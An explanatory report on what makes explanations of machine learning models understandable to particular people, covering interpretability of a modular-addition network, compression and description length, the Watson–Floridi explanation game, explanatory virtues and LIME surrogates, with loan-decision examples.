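# What makes an explanation of a machine learning model understandable to a particular person

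## What is being explained, and what counts as understanding it?

A machine learning model is a function that turns inputs into outputs by doing arithmetic with learned numbers called weights. It might turn a loan application into a risk score, or half a sentence into a prediction of the next word. A training algorithm sets the weights. In the most common method, as Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018) describes it, the algorithm takes in a large collection of inputs paired with their correct outputs and produces a function that can also predict outputs for new inputs.

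Research that tries to make machine learning models understandable to people is usually called "explainable AI" or "interpretability." It is needed because the people who build a model can look up every weight in it and still be unable to tell why it behaves as it does. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the AI company Anthropic describes the strategies that its Claude language models learn in training as inscrutable to their developers. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) still finds only partial explanations, and only of processes simpler than the models' more impressive abilities.

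Neural networks are hard to understand partly because their units affect one another in such complicated ways that scientists cannot easily match the units' activity to anything people recognise in the data, as Beisbart and Räz (2022) point out in *Philosophy of science at sea*. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, adds that individual weights are often the wrong things to study, because many networks represent abstract properties of their training data in patterns that do not line up with single weights. Knowing those patterns would explain more than knowing the individual weights.

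### Goal, algorithm, implementation

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that any information-processing system can be studied at three levels. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies his scheme to language models. Marr used a cash register as an example. At the first level, the register's goal is arithmetic, which is why the order in which a shopper hands over the goods doesn't affect the total. One can know this without knowing the other two levels, which are the procedure the register uses to add and what it is made of.

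A small network shows how far apart the levels can be. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a network to add two numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 and 20 make 7. From 30% of the possible pairs, it learned to answer nearly all the others correctly.

| Level | Question | In the adding network | Known before the analysis? |
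| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | What problem does the system solve? | Addition with remainder 113 | Yes, the researchers chose it |
| Algorithm | By what steps, on what representations? | Rotation around a circle | No |
| Implementation | What carries out the steps? | Matrix arithmetic on the weights | Yes, every number |

Working out the middle row took detailed reverse engineering. The network turns each number *a* into an angle, *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number, and stores the sine and cosine of that angle. It then uses identities from school trigonometry to combine the sines and cosines of the two inputs into the sine and cosine of *w*(*a* + *b*). Finally, it scores every candidate answer *c* by cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). The score reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right remainder, because the angle is then a whole number of turns.

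One value of *k* would not separate the right answer from the wrong ones very well. For 100 and 20, the wrong answer 15 scores 0.998 with *k* = 14 but −0.99 with *k* = 35. The network adds up the scores for five values of *k* (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and only the right answer scores high on all of them.

The best evidence for this account comes from intervening on the network. Performance fell to chance when Nanda and colleagues removed the five key frequencies, but improved slightly when they removed the other 95% of frequencies. This is unusually good evidence, but it comes from a very small model and does not show that every network adds this way. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that earlier analyses of networks trained on this task disagreed about the mechanism, and reconciles them only through a more abstract description.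 However, *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in a quite different kind of model, one that generates images.

The weights determined the algorithm, but having the weights did not mean knowing the algorithm. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, agree that the low-level facts about a network fix everything else about it, and hold that researchers know essentially all there is to know formally about the implementation. Even so, a person can know those facts without knowing what follows from them, and in this case deriving the algorithm was the hard part.

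A second case is the MOS 6502, a processor in early home computers. Engineers had reconstructed its complete wiring, down to its 3,510 transistors, and could simulate it perfectly. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, ran three video games on the simulation and studied it with the standard methods of neuroscience. They removed transistors one at a time and found 1,565 whose loss made no difference and 1,560 whose loss stopped every game. The loss of certain others stopped only one game, such as Donkey Kong, even though those transistors carry out small general-purpose steps such as adding bits. The experiment shows that complete data and a perfect simulation can leave a system's workings obscure, though better methods might have revealed more.

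We can sometimes explain a model's behaviour from what it was trained to do, without looking at its weights. Ku and colleagues describe experiments in which GPT-4, a language model from 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29. GPT-4 was trained to predict the next piece of text, and 30 presumably appears in text more often than 29. That explains the gap in accuracy, but not how the model counts.

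### Four things people want explained

Lipton recounts a case in which researchers trained a model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The model gave patients a lower risk if they also had asthma, presumably because hospitals had treated such patients more aggressively and more of them had lived. A doctor who sees a low score for an asthmatic patient could ask any of the following:

- Why did this patient get a low score? Her asthma lowered it. That explains one output.
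- How does the model treat asthma in general? It lowers the risk score. That explains the model's general behaviour.
- Why did fewer asthmatic patients die? They got more intensive care. That explains something about the world, with the model at most as a clue.
- Would it be right to treat this patient less urgently? No, and the answer concerns the justification of a decision.

A good answer to one of these questions can be a bad answer to another. The doctor may have a correct explanation of the score and still do harm by acting on the score.

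Explaining the world with a model's help is the subject of a separate literature. In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Beisbart (2025) considers networks that forecast the weather almost as well as a leading conventional model, though their developers built in almost no meteorology. He argues that whether such a network helps anyone understand why a thunderstorm occurred depends on whether it contains an explanation of the storm, and scientists typically cannot tell whether it does. Justifying a decision is harder to separate from explaining it. Beisbart and Räz suggest that a legal right to an explanation is arguably a right to the reasons that justify a decision, but they concede that giving those reasons requires some explanation of how the decision came about. The rest of this report deals with explanations of single outputs and of general behaviour, and discusses the other two kinds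 only where they are relevant to these.

### Explanation, explaining and understanding

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a survey of over 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences, treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question. Such questions usually concern why one thing happened instead of another. Someone who asks why a program labelled a picture "spider" tends to mean "spider instead of beetle", and "it has eight legs, and beetles have six" answers that. With models, a why-question often leads to a how-question, because explaining why a model produced an output may mean explaining how the model computed it.

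The word "explanation" can mean the content of an answer or the activity of giving it. Miller separates the product from two processes, working out the explanation and communicating it to someone else. Below, "explanation" means the content, and "explaining" means communicating it. Explaining does not always produce understanding. For example, a bank can send a customer a letter with the right content that she still does not understand.

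Beisbart and Räz discuss a proposal by Erasmus and colleagues that explanations of neural networks are already available, since one can regard a network as a web of causes and cite those causes. On this view, people lack only a version they can understand. Beisbart and Räz reply that researchers would hardly put so much work into explainability if it took no effort to achieve. Both sides could accept that something is missing when a person has a complete causal account and can do nothing with it. They disagree about whether that account counts as an explanation.

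Understanding, in the sense used here, is a grasp of why or how a model behaves as it does. It comes in degrees and shows in what a person can infer and do. Beisbart sets out a list of relevant abilities from the philosopher Hills. Suppose a model gave a loan applicant a bad score because her debts were high for her income. On Hills's account, she understands this if she correctly believes it and can follow the explanation when someone gives it, put it in her own words, and infer the score from it. She must also be able to handle similar cases, such as what the score would have been with smaller debts. This means answering a what-if question, which is a question about how the output would change if the input or some part of the model were different.

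The feeling of understanding is a poor guide to it. Beisbart cites a warning from the philosopher Trout that the satisfying sense of having understood has accompanied explanations that explained very little. Anthropic's researchers came across a case that could easily produce it. When Claude adds 36 and 59, they found, one path in the network estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out the last digit. If a user asks how it got 95, the model outputs the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Most readers would recognise every step of that, feel that they had understood, and be wrong. (The two-path account is itself incomplete, since Anthropic's method captures only a fraction of the computation.)

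### Accuracy, simplicity, relevance

The accuracy of an explanation is how well it matches what the model does, so a model whose predictions are usually wrong can still have a fully accurate explanation. An explanation can match the model's outputs but not the steps that produce them. For example, the explanation "It adds the numbers and takes off 113 when the total reaches 113" fits the adding network's outputs very well but gets its steps wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also ask that an explanation match the internal steps, and "faithful" here describes an explanation that matches both outputs and steps.

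Simplicity is how short the explanation is in a stated language, measured, for instance, in rules, variables or bits. The length depends on the language used. The circle algorithm takes a few lines in trigonometry but many more in words that a ten-year-old knows.

Relevance is how far the explanation answers the person's question and serves their purpose in asking it. A person who wonders why the network gave 7 for 100 and 20, when they expected 120, needs to hear about the remainder but not about the cosines that interested Nanda and colleagues.

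A trace is the complete record of every step a model computes on one input, and researchers disagree about whether it is itself an explanation. Simulatability has two senses. Lipton calls a model simulatable if it is small enough for a person to work through every calculation in reasonable time, while other researchers call an explanation simulatable if it lets a person predict the model's outputs.

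An idealisation is a deliberate falsehood that brings out what matters. It is an idealisation to say that the adding network scores answers with five pure cosine waves, because the waves account for only 95% of the variation in its scores and the rest is unimportant detail. A machine concept is a distinction that a model uses in its computation but that the person asking may have no word or idea for. Zednik notes that models often learn features too subtle for people to recognise or label.

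### Who is asking

An inquirer is the particular person who asks for an explanation, with their own question, concepts, abilities and purpose. A bank can train a model on repayments to turn a person's record into a risk score. A hospital can train one on deaths, and the arithmetic may be the same in both.

One explanation may not serve everyone who asks about a model, even if they all ask about the same one. An applicant whom a bank has refused wants to know what to change before she applies again, or which mistaken premise to contest. A doctor wants to know whether to disregard the model's score for a particular patient. In one of Zednik's examples, an auditor has to find out whether the model has learned to associate a foreign place of birth with high risk. An interpretability researcher might want to know which representations and steps lead from the record to the score.

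Three questions follow:

1. If an explanation is accurate and simple, what else does it need?
2. Must it be understandable to the very person who asked, or is it enough that somebody could understand it?
3. Does a person who carries out a model's whole computation for themselves thereby understand the model?

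## Why are accuracy and simplicity not enough?

There is a good case that accuracy and simplicity are enough, or nearly enough. It starts from the difference between understanding and memorising. Wilkenfeld (2019), in *Understanding as Compression*, describes students who have just crammed for a logic exam and can recite proofs of 20 or 30 steps that he, their teacher, could not. He doesn't need to, because he can rebuild the proofs from a few basic facts and rules. A fellow student of his once memorised an entire proof for an exam, and would have been lost if he had forgotten one step in the middle.

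Wilkenfeld concludes that understanding something means holding information about it in compressed form. On his account, one person understands a thing better than another to the extent that she can generate more useful information about it from a shorter accurate description. Suppose a bank's model approves a loan when income minus debt exceeds 10 (all amounts here are in thousands). Someone who knows this rule can work out the decision on any applicant, including future ones. Someone who has memorised a thousand past decisions can do far less with that information, even though there is much more of it to store.

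### The shortest total description

To measure compression, Wilkenfeld borrows from a statistical method called minimum description length, which grew out of work by Jorma Rissanen in 1978. Its central idea, as *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) puts it, is that the best explanation of some data is the shortest description of them. In the simplest version, which Grünwald (2004), in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, explains for newcomers, one chooses the hypothesis *H* that makes this sum as small as possible:

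L(*H*) + L(*D*|*H*)

*D* is the data, here the model's decisions on a list of applicants. L(*H*) is the length of the hypothesis in bits. L(*D*|*H*) is the number of bits needed to describe the data to someone who already has the hypothesis. This term is zero if the hypothesis gives every decision correctly. Otherwise the description is a list of corrections, which gets longer with every error.

Suppose the bank's model has decided on 1,000 applicants. Recording the decisions without a rule takes 1,000 bits, one for each applicant. Suppose the rule about income minus debt takes 120 bits to write down. It has no exceptions, so its total is 120 bits. A rougher rule that uses only debt might take 70 bits but get 20 applicants wrong. Picking out one applicant among 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so the corrections add 200 bits and the total is 270, which makes the full rule better. But if the rougher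 rule got only four applicants wrong, its total would be 110 bits and it would be the better rule. The formula measures both accuracy and simplicity in bits, which fixes how much added simplicity makes up for a given loss of accuracy.

It also gives a reason to want simplicity. In one of Wilkenfeld's examples, a tenth-degree polynomial fits 22 noisy data points more closely than a quadratic, but only because it fits the noise too, and it would predict new points worse. A penalty on length guards against this.

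### Short, exact and no help

A zip file of the 1,000 decisions would lose nothing, and it would be shorter than the list if the decisions had any pattern that the software could exploit. Yet nobody learns anything about the model from looking at a zip file. *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) points out that a fair measure of the file's length includes the instructions for unpacking it, which make it longer. Those instructions would not help anyone understand the model either, because a person who follows them only gets back the original list of decisions.

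An accurate and simple explanation can still be hard to understand, partly because a person may be unable to find the part they need. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, suggest that a good explanation may need to be "locally decodable", which means that a person can retrieve and use a small part of it without going through the whole. They argue that a compressed explanation without this property takes a lot of computation to consult and is useless for human understanding.

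Wilkenfeld considers a similar objection, about someone who shortens a proof by noting that certain symbols happen to repeat. He replies that his account is about understanding in persons, so compression counts only if a person could reconstruct the information from it. People can't decompress a zip file in their heads, so this rules out the zip file, but it does so by relying on what people are able to do, which is separate from how short or accurate the file is.

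People don't have this difficulty with the next example. Let *v* = (income − debt)/√2. The bank can then restate its rule as "approve when *v* exceeds 7.07" (10/√2, rounded), which gives the same decisions with one variable instead of two. The choice of *v* is also plausible, because many statistical methods define new variables by rotating axes. If one plots applicants with income on one axis and debt on the other, *v* is one of the coordinates after rotating the axes by 45 degrees.

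Now consider an applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 45, whom the model refuses.

| | Income | Debt | Income − debt | *v* | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applicant | 50 | 45 | 5 | 3.54 | Refused |
| Her sister | 50 | 35 | 15 | 10.61 | Approved |
| Her colleague | 60 | 45 | 15 | 10.61 | Approved |

A letter from the bank that gives her *v* as 3.54 and the threshold as 7.07 is accurate and very short. She can check that 3.54 is less than 7.07, but she can't tell what would have to change. From the original rule she can work out that she needs to pay off a little more than 5, or earn a little more than 5 extra. The letter is so short because the bank left out the definition of *v*. With the definition included, the restated rule is longer than the original, so counting variables was a bad way to measure simplicity. Whether she needs the definition depends on what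 she already knew, and so does the length of the explanation.

Even the original rule, which is true, short and in words the applicant knows, may not answer her question. Suppose she asks why the model refused her when it approved her sister. The sisters have the same income, so the answer is that her debt is higher by 10. If she had compared herself with her colleague, who has the same debt, the answer would have been that her income is lower by 10. The model, its rule and its decision on her are the same in both cases. The two answers are also equally accurate and equally long, so accuracy and simplicity can't be used to choose between them.

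She can derive either answer from the rule because it has only one line and two variables. If the model had 300 variables and her sister differed from her on 40 of them, explaining would mostly mean finding the difference that mattered.

### Short in which language?

Mathematicians have a measure of length that seems not to depend on anyone's vocabulary. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. One has to pick a programming language first, but the choice makes only a limited difference. According to the invariance theorem, for any two general-purpose languages *U* and *V* there is a constant *c* such that, for every string *x*,

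|K*ᵤ*(*x*) − K*ᵥ*(*x*)| ≤ *c*

where K*ᵤ* and K*ᵥ* are the complexities in the two languages. The proof rests on translation. Anyone who has a program in Python and wants one in the older language LISP can write a Python interpreter in LISP and put it in front of the program. The interpreter adds the same number of bits whatever the program does. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), which uses these two languages as its example, concedes that the constant may be large but notes that it is irrelevant for strings that are long enough.

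People can take in only short explanations, and for these the constant *c* matters a great deal. Suppose one explanation is shorter than another in one language. Changing the language could lengthen the first by up to *c* and shorten the second by up to *c*, so the theorem guarantees their order only if their lengths differ by more than 2*c*. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes Kolmogorov's view that reasonable languages would agree to within hundreds of bits. "Approve when income minus debt exceeds 10" has 41 characters, and "approve when *v* exceeds 7.07" has 27. At eight bits per character, they differ by 112 bits, which is well within the margin Kolmogorov was willing to ignore.

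Changing the language can make any explanation the shortest. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to take any language and any long program, and define a new language that is the same except that one very short command runs that program. The letter *v* is a milder example, since it stands for a subtraction and a division in one character. *LT^2C^2* (2013), which is about how complex short sequences are in a "language of thought", treats this dependence on the underlying machine as a fundamental problem for short sequences.

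Wilkenfeld addresses this by saying that the choice of language doesn't matter much if the language is expressive enough and the data are rich enough. This is reasonable when the hypotheses fit the data unequally well, because with a million decisions the corrections outweigh any constant difference between languages. But when two explanations are equally accurate, they leave the same corrections, so L(*D*|*H*) is the same for both, however many decisions there are. The comparison then rests only on L(*H*), which depends on the language.

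### Length for a particular person

The natural fix is to let the inquirer determine the language. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define conciseness, one of their measures of simplicity, as the length of an explanation relative to a background theory *B*, written |*E*|*ʙ*. They have scientific background in mind, but *B* could also be whatever the inquirer already knows. The applicant understands income, debt and subtraction but has never heard of *v*, so for her the restated rule has to include the definition of *v* and is longer than the original. For an analyst at the bank who has worked with *v* every day for a year, the restated rule is shorter, and both results seem right.

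The repair also helps with a problem case from logic. Logicians can build the whole of propositional logic from one connective, the Sheffer stroke, where *A*|*B* means "not both *A* and *B*". "Not *A*" becomes *A*|*A*, and "*A* and *B*" becomes (*A*|*B*)|(*A*|*B*). Wilkenfeld reports an argument by the philosopher Paul Humphreys that such systems are more unified than the usual ones, which have more connectives and axioms, but much less helpful for understanding. Wilkenfeld's explanation is that most of us learn the Sheffer-stroke system by brute memorisation. Having fewer connectives and axioms does not make the system simpler to hold in mind for people who grew up with "and", "or" and "not".

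This repair makes the simplicity of an explanation relative to a person, so the applicant and an analyst can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders without either being mistaken. Accepting this is a step towards explanatory pragmatism, the view that what counts as a good explanation depends on the people it is for. It also makes simplicity harder to measure in practice, since nobody can calculate the length of an explanation for the applicant without first finding out what she knows.

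Measuring simplicity relative to a person's knowledge doesn't solve every problem. If a programmer knows an unzipping algorithm by heart, the zip file is short relative to her knowledge. She still can't understand what's in it, because knowing a procedure doesn't mean she can carry it out on thousands of bits. The measure also doesn't help in the sister's case, because "Your debt is higher by 10" and "your income is lower by 10" are equally short in the applicant's own language.

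Wilkenfeld's full definition avoids both problems because it requires more than accuracy and brevity. The person must have a process that can unpack the description, and what she unpacks must be of a kind that is useful in the context. For example, knowing which fonts a logic textbook uses doesn't help someone understand logic. Wilkenfeld is less attached to the accuracy requirement, and says that anyone convinced that falsehoods can contribute to understanding may drop it.

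A commentator suggested to him that his account needed only usefulness and could drop compression. He answers that understanding lets people handle new cases, and that it would be odd to rank someone who can derive one new consequence of a theory equally with someone who can produce whole new proofs. On his view, what matters is how much a person can derive relative to how much she has to store, which is compression. This is a good answer, and it explains why memorising a model's decisions is a poor way to understand it. But it supports compression only as one requirement among several, and the compression view is plausible only if it includes the inquirer's abilities and purposes.

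### The explanation game

Watson and Floridi, in *The Explanation Game*, make the inquirer part of the definition from the start. They describe an idealised game for two players. Alice wants to know why a model gave a certain output, and Bob, who is entirely on her side, can run the model on any input at little or no cost. Bob succeeds if he gets Alice to the point where she can correctly answer what-if questions about inputs similar to the one she asked about. A round goes like this:

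1. Alice states what she is after. She names the output that she expected or wanted instead, the terms in which she wants the answer, the actions she is choosing between and the hypotheses she has in mind. She also gives a probability to each hypothesis and a value to each action under each hypothesis.
2. Bob translates the model's inputs and outputs into Alice's terms. He might group pixels into patches, or genes into biological pathways. If she suspects that postcode is standing in for race, he has to bring in outside data on race, and that introduces errors of its own.
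3. Bob fits a simpler model, *g*, to the outputs of the original model, *f*. This is his explanation. It could be a weighted sum of a few variables or a short list of if-then rules.
4. Alice asks what-if questions about *g* until she feels able to answer them herself. The picture of *g* that she has formed by then is a third model, *h*.
5. The players score the explanation for accuracy, simplicity and relevance. They can then play another round with different settings.

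The first two scores are average errors over *n* inputs. Accuracy is the average difference between the outputs of Bob's model *g* and the original model *f*, and simplicity is the average difference between the outputs of Alice's model *h* and Bob's model *g*. Watson and Floridi don't measure simplicity by counting bits or variables. They doubt that a notion of simplicity independent of any mind makes sense, and say that it would be of little use to Alice anyway if she understood the officially more complex explanation better. On their measure, "approve when *v* exceeds 7.07" is not simple for the loan applicant, because she couldn't predict the rule's output from a person's income and debt.

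Whether an explanation helps Alice depends heavily on the contrast she names in the first step. Watson and Floridi give the example of a model that reads handwritten digits and mistakes a 1 for a 7. "Because it has no closed loops" explains why the model didn't answer 8 or 9, but Alice wants to know why it didn't answer 1. They criticize two of the most popular explanation methods, LIME and SHAP, for not letting her specify such a contrast. Both methods give each input variable a weight for its contribution to an output, and by default they explain how the output differs from the average one. The loan applicant would learn why her result differs from a typical applicant's, which may not explain why it differs from her sister's.

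The terms that Alice asks for make up a "level of abstraction", which is Watson and Floridi's name for a set of variables that describe the system. For digits, she will probably prefer curves and edges to pixels. Watson and Floridi think it may be impossible to rank explanations at different levels against each other, but that several together can give Alice a fuller picture, so she may want to play rounds at more than one level.

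#### Scoring relevance

The argument for a third score uses the example of a bank that lends only to people who are white or wealthy. The bank refuses Alice, who is black and poor, and tells her the reason was her finances. This is accurate, since the bank would have approved her if she had been wealthy. But it would also have approved her if she had been white, so her race is an equally accurate and equally simple explanation, and only that one would help her decide whether to sue. If accuracy and simplicity were the only tests, a bank like this could get away with discrimination as long as the black applicants it refused also fell short in some other respect.

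Watson and Floridi measure relevance by how well off Alice can expect to be if she takes the best action open to her in the light of the explanation, *E*. For each action *a*, she multiplies its value under each hypothesis *c* by the probability she now gives to that hypothesis, and adds up the results:

expected value of *a* = Σ P(*c*|*E*) × *u*(*a*, *c*)

Suppose suing is worth 5 to her if race decided the matter and −1 if only her finances did, and not suing is worth 0. At first she thinks the two equally likely, so the expected value of suing is 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 1 = 2. An explanation that convinces her it was race raises the value of her best action to 5, while one that convinces her it was only her finances lowers it to 0, because she would then not sue. The explanation that cites race scores higher, as it should.

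However, the measure gives a strange result if the bank really did refuse her for her finances alone. When she learns this, the expected value of her best action falls from 2 to 0, so the explanation scores badly, even though without it she would have sued and lost 1. The score measures how good the news is rather than how much the explanation helps her decide. A better measure would be how much she gains by acting on the explanation compared with how she would have acted without it, which here is 1.

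#### What the players can be sure of reaching

An explanation is on the Pareto frontier if nobody can improve it in one of the three respects without making it worse in another. Watson and Floridi argue that the players are almost certain to reach this frontier, given three conditions:

- The families of models from which Bob and Alice choose are not too flexible. In technical terms they have finite VC dimension, which means that there is a limit to how many data points they can label in every possible way. This makes the measured errors approach the true ones as the players try more inputs.
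- Every what-if question has one answer that the data can settle. This holds if the questions concern only the model's own inputs, because Bob can just run the model. It can fail once he brings in outside variables such as race.
- Alice is perfectly rational. She updates her probabilities by Bayes's theorem and always picks the action with the highest expected value.

Watson and Floridi add that a round takes a manageable amount of time if each of its steps does, but Bob's translation into Alice's terms may take too long. If he tried every subset of *d* input variables, he would have to check 2*ᵈ* possibilities, which is over a billion for 30 variables. He therefore needs some way to narrow them down, and they think the right way to do that will always depend on the context.

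An explanation on the frontier is the best available for the settings of that round, but it may still be a bad one. Watson and Floridi let Alice set limits on how much error, complexity and irrelevance she can accept, and they point out that the whole frontier may lie outside those limits. If it does, she has to relax the limits or start again with other settings.

They also acknowledge that the game requires a lot of Alice. They defend this in part by saying that Alice could be a system of many people and machines rather than one person. That makes her perfect rationality more plausible, but it weakens the case that the game is about understanding in the ordinary sense. If software answers the what-if questions for Alice, the simplicity score can be excellent even though no person in the system understands the model. The loan applicant has a letter from the bank and no team, so the proposal's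 three separate scores are much more useful to them than the convergence result.

### More virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi approach the subject from the side of science. They start from a case in which two research groups studied the same kind of small network and gave explanations that both seemed valid but contradicted each other. They want principled grounds for preferring one explanation to another, and they collect from the philosophy of science a list of "explanatory virtues", features that make an explanation more likely to be true. Besides accuracy, simplicity and freedom from contradiction, the main ones are:

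- **Precision.** The explanation rules a lot out. "Dropped objects fall at 9.8 metres per second squared" is more precise than "dropped objects fall".
- **Co-explanation.** The explanation accounts for observations jointly, beyond what it does for each one alone. Suppose that according to some explanation two outputs always agree, but each is as likely to be yes as no. If both turn out to be yes, the explanation gave this a probability of ½, whereas two separate coin tosses would give ¼. The gain is log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = 1 bit.
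- **Fruitfulness.** It correctly predicts observations that nobody had when they came up with it.
- **Falsifiability.** Some possible observation would count against it.
- **Being hard to vary.** No small change to it would do as well. One can explain winter by the grief of the goddess Demeter, but another goddess with another grief would serve equally well. The tilt of the Earth's axis has no such spare parts.
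- **Lawfulness.** It appeals to general principles.

They hold that an explanation must be falsifiable and give a step-by-step causal account. They regard simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary as the most important virtues for choosing between explanations that meet both requirements.

Some of these virtues are closer to accuracy and simplicity than they seem. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define a hard-to-vary explanation as one that no small edit can improve on the score log(accuracy) − complexity, where accuracy is the probability that the explanation assigns to the data. Data with probability *P* take about −log₂ *P* bits to encode, so this score is the negative of the total length that the minimum description length principle minimizes. Under this formal definition, an explanation is hard to vary when no small edit shortens the total description. Fruitfulness does add something to accuracy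 and simplicity, since it depends on data that the explanation has not yet been tested on.

By these standards the trace of a model's computation does well on accuracy, precision and causal detail. But it compresses nothing, treats every input separately and predicts nothing new, and so Ayonrinde and Jaburi count it as a valid explanation but not a good one. In 2025 they also assessed four methods that interpretability researchers use:

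| Method | What it provides | In its favour | Against it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clustering | Groups of similar inputs or internal states, with a typical member to stand for each group | Researchers can test it, and can make it as simple as they like | It gives no causal account and usually fits complex models poorly |
| Sparse autoencoders | A dictionary of features, a few of which add up to any given internal state | It makes testable predictions about new inputs, and one dictionary covers many states | Some features hardly affect the model's output, so researchers could vary them freely |
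| Circuits | A part of the network, matched to a causal diagram that people can follow | Researchers can test it by intervening on the network | Most work treats circuits one at a time, with few general laws to connect them |
| Compact proofs | A proof, based on an explanation from some other method, that the model performs at least so well | It rewards accuracy and simplicity directly | Nobody yet knows how to get informative proofs for much larger models |

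They consider compact proofs the most promising of the four methods. In this method, a more faithful explanation lets researchers prove a stronger guarantee with less computation, so the strength of the guarantee measures accuracy and the amount of computation measures simplicity. They find that the other three neglect unification and general laws.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's discussion of sparse autoencoders shows that much can depend on how simplicity is measured. Researchers usually measure the simplicity of these explanations by counting how many features are active at once. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that measuring description length in bits instead avoided unwanted splitting of one feature into several, gave a principled way to choose the size of the dictionary, and made the resulting explanation unique. They still regard the right measure of simplicity for interpretability as an open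 question.

Virtues of this kind help researchers decide which explanation is true, and interpretability research needs that help. The loan applicant instead needs to know which of two true explanations answers her question. Her debt is higher than her sister's, and her income is lower than her colleague's. Both statements are precise and falsifiable, and both follow from the same general rule. Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow that researchers with different goals may weight the virtues differently, but no weighting will favour one of these explanations over the other, because they differ only in which question they answer.

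## Can a partly false explanation still give understanding?

An explanation that a person can follow usually must be far simpler than the model, so it will misdescribe the model somewhere. Some researchers think this rules out real understanding. Others point out that scientists regularly explain things with falsehoods.

### Fitting a simple model to a complex one

A surrogate is a simple model that someone fits to the outputs of a complex one in order to learn about the complex one. LIME, one of the two popular methods that Watson and Floridi criticise, builds a surrogate for a single output:

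1. It makes many slightly altered copies of the input that the person asked about.
2. It runs the complex model on each copy and records the output.
3. It fits a weighted sum of the input variables to those outputs, and counts the copies closest to the original input most.
4. It reports the variables with the largest weights.

Suppose the bank replaces its old rule with a model that computes income − debt²/45 and approves anyone who scores above 10. (Nobody would need a surrogate for a formula this short, but it can stand in for a model with millions of weights.) The applicant, with an income of 50 and a debt of 45, scores 5. If the altered copies stay very close to her, the fit comes out as

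surrogate score = 45 + income − 2 × debt

| | Income | Debt | Model's score | Surrogate's score | Same decision? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applicant | 50 | 45 | 5.0 | 5.0 | Yes, refused |
| Applicant after paying off 3 | 50 | 42 | 10.8 | 11.0 | Yes, approved |
| Her sister | 50 | 35 | 22.8 | 25.0 | Yes, approved |
| A trainee | 12 | 15 | 7.0 | 27.0 | No, the model refuses him |

The surrogate is almost exactly right near the applicant, so she can learn from it that paying off debt helps her about twice as much as earning the same amount extra. It is wrong for the trainee because it adds 60 points for his smaller debt, while the model adds only 40. Even where the two scores agree, the surrogate is not faithful to the model's steps, because the model squares the debt and the surrogate doesn't.

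### Rationalisation or idealisation?

Critics say that surrogates rationalise what models do, much as a person might give a respectable reason for something they did on other grounds. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) set out this objection in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* before replying to it. Babic and colleagues argue that a surrogate offers a rationalisation instead of a genuine explanation and leaves people with "ersatz" understanding. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin adds that an explanation completely faithful to the model would equal the model, making the original unnecessary. Hatherley and colleagues also cite an experiment in which explanation methods gave intuitively reassuring explanations of untrained models.

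Rudin's argument counts against a simple explanation of everything the model computes, but not against "with a debt of 42 you would have got the loan", which is exactly true and much shorter than the model. The experiment is more worrying, because it means an explanation can look convincing when the model has learned nothing.

The philosopher Fleisher accepts that surrogates compute something different from the model and sometimes give different outputs. He denies that this prevents understanding, because the same is true of idealisations in science. The ideal gas law, for example, treats a gas as particles that don't interact. Real particles do, but at low pressure and high temperature this hardly affects the relation between pressure, volume and temperature. Leaving the interactions out makes it clear that they don't matter. According to Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, Fleisher thinks that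 methods like LIME idealise models in this way because they meet three conditions:

- **They simplify.** A person can follow a weighted sum.
- **They flag what makes a difference.** Variables with no weight drop out, which marks them as unimportant to this output.
- **They focus on one causal pattern.** LIME looks at small changes around the applicant, which she might be able to make, and ignores what the model does with very different people.

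Fleisher counts features such as simplicity as evidence of a good idealisation only if the surrogate model also predicts the original model's outputs well, because a crude falsehood can be simple too.

Sullivan agrees that a partly false explanation can give understanding, but doubts that current methods idealise successfully. She contrasts the gas law with a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch health institute built in 2021. To save computation, the model treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. People needed the model to compare sources accurately, and this simplification put too much of the blame on farms, so the institute later removed it.

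Sullivan suggests tests for telling good idealisations from bad ones. A surrogate passes the "map" test if it gives the same output as the model for every input. It passes the "elimination" test if removing all the variables it treats as irrelevant leaves the model's decision unchanged. A weaker version of either test requires only that the condition hold with a probability above some threshold. In one comparison she cites, the best method agreed with the model on only about 85% of outputs, and LIME often did worse. She knows of no experiment that tests elimination directly, but LIME and SHAP are so easy to manipulate that she doubts they would reliably pass.

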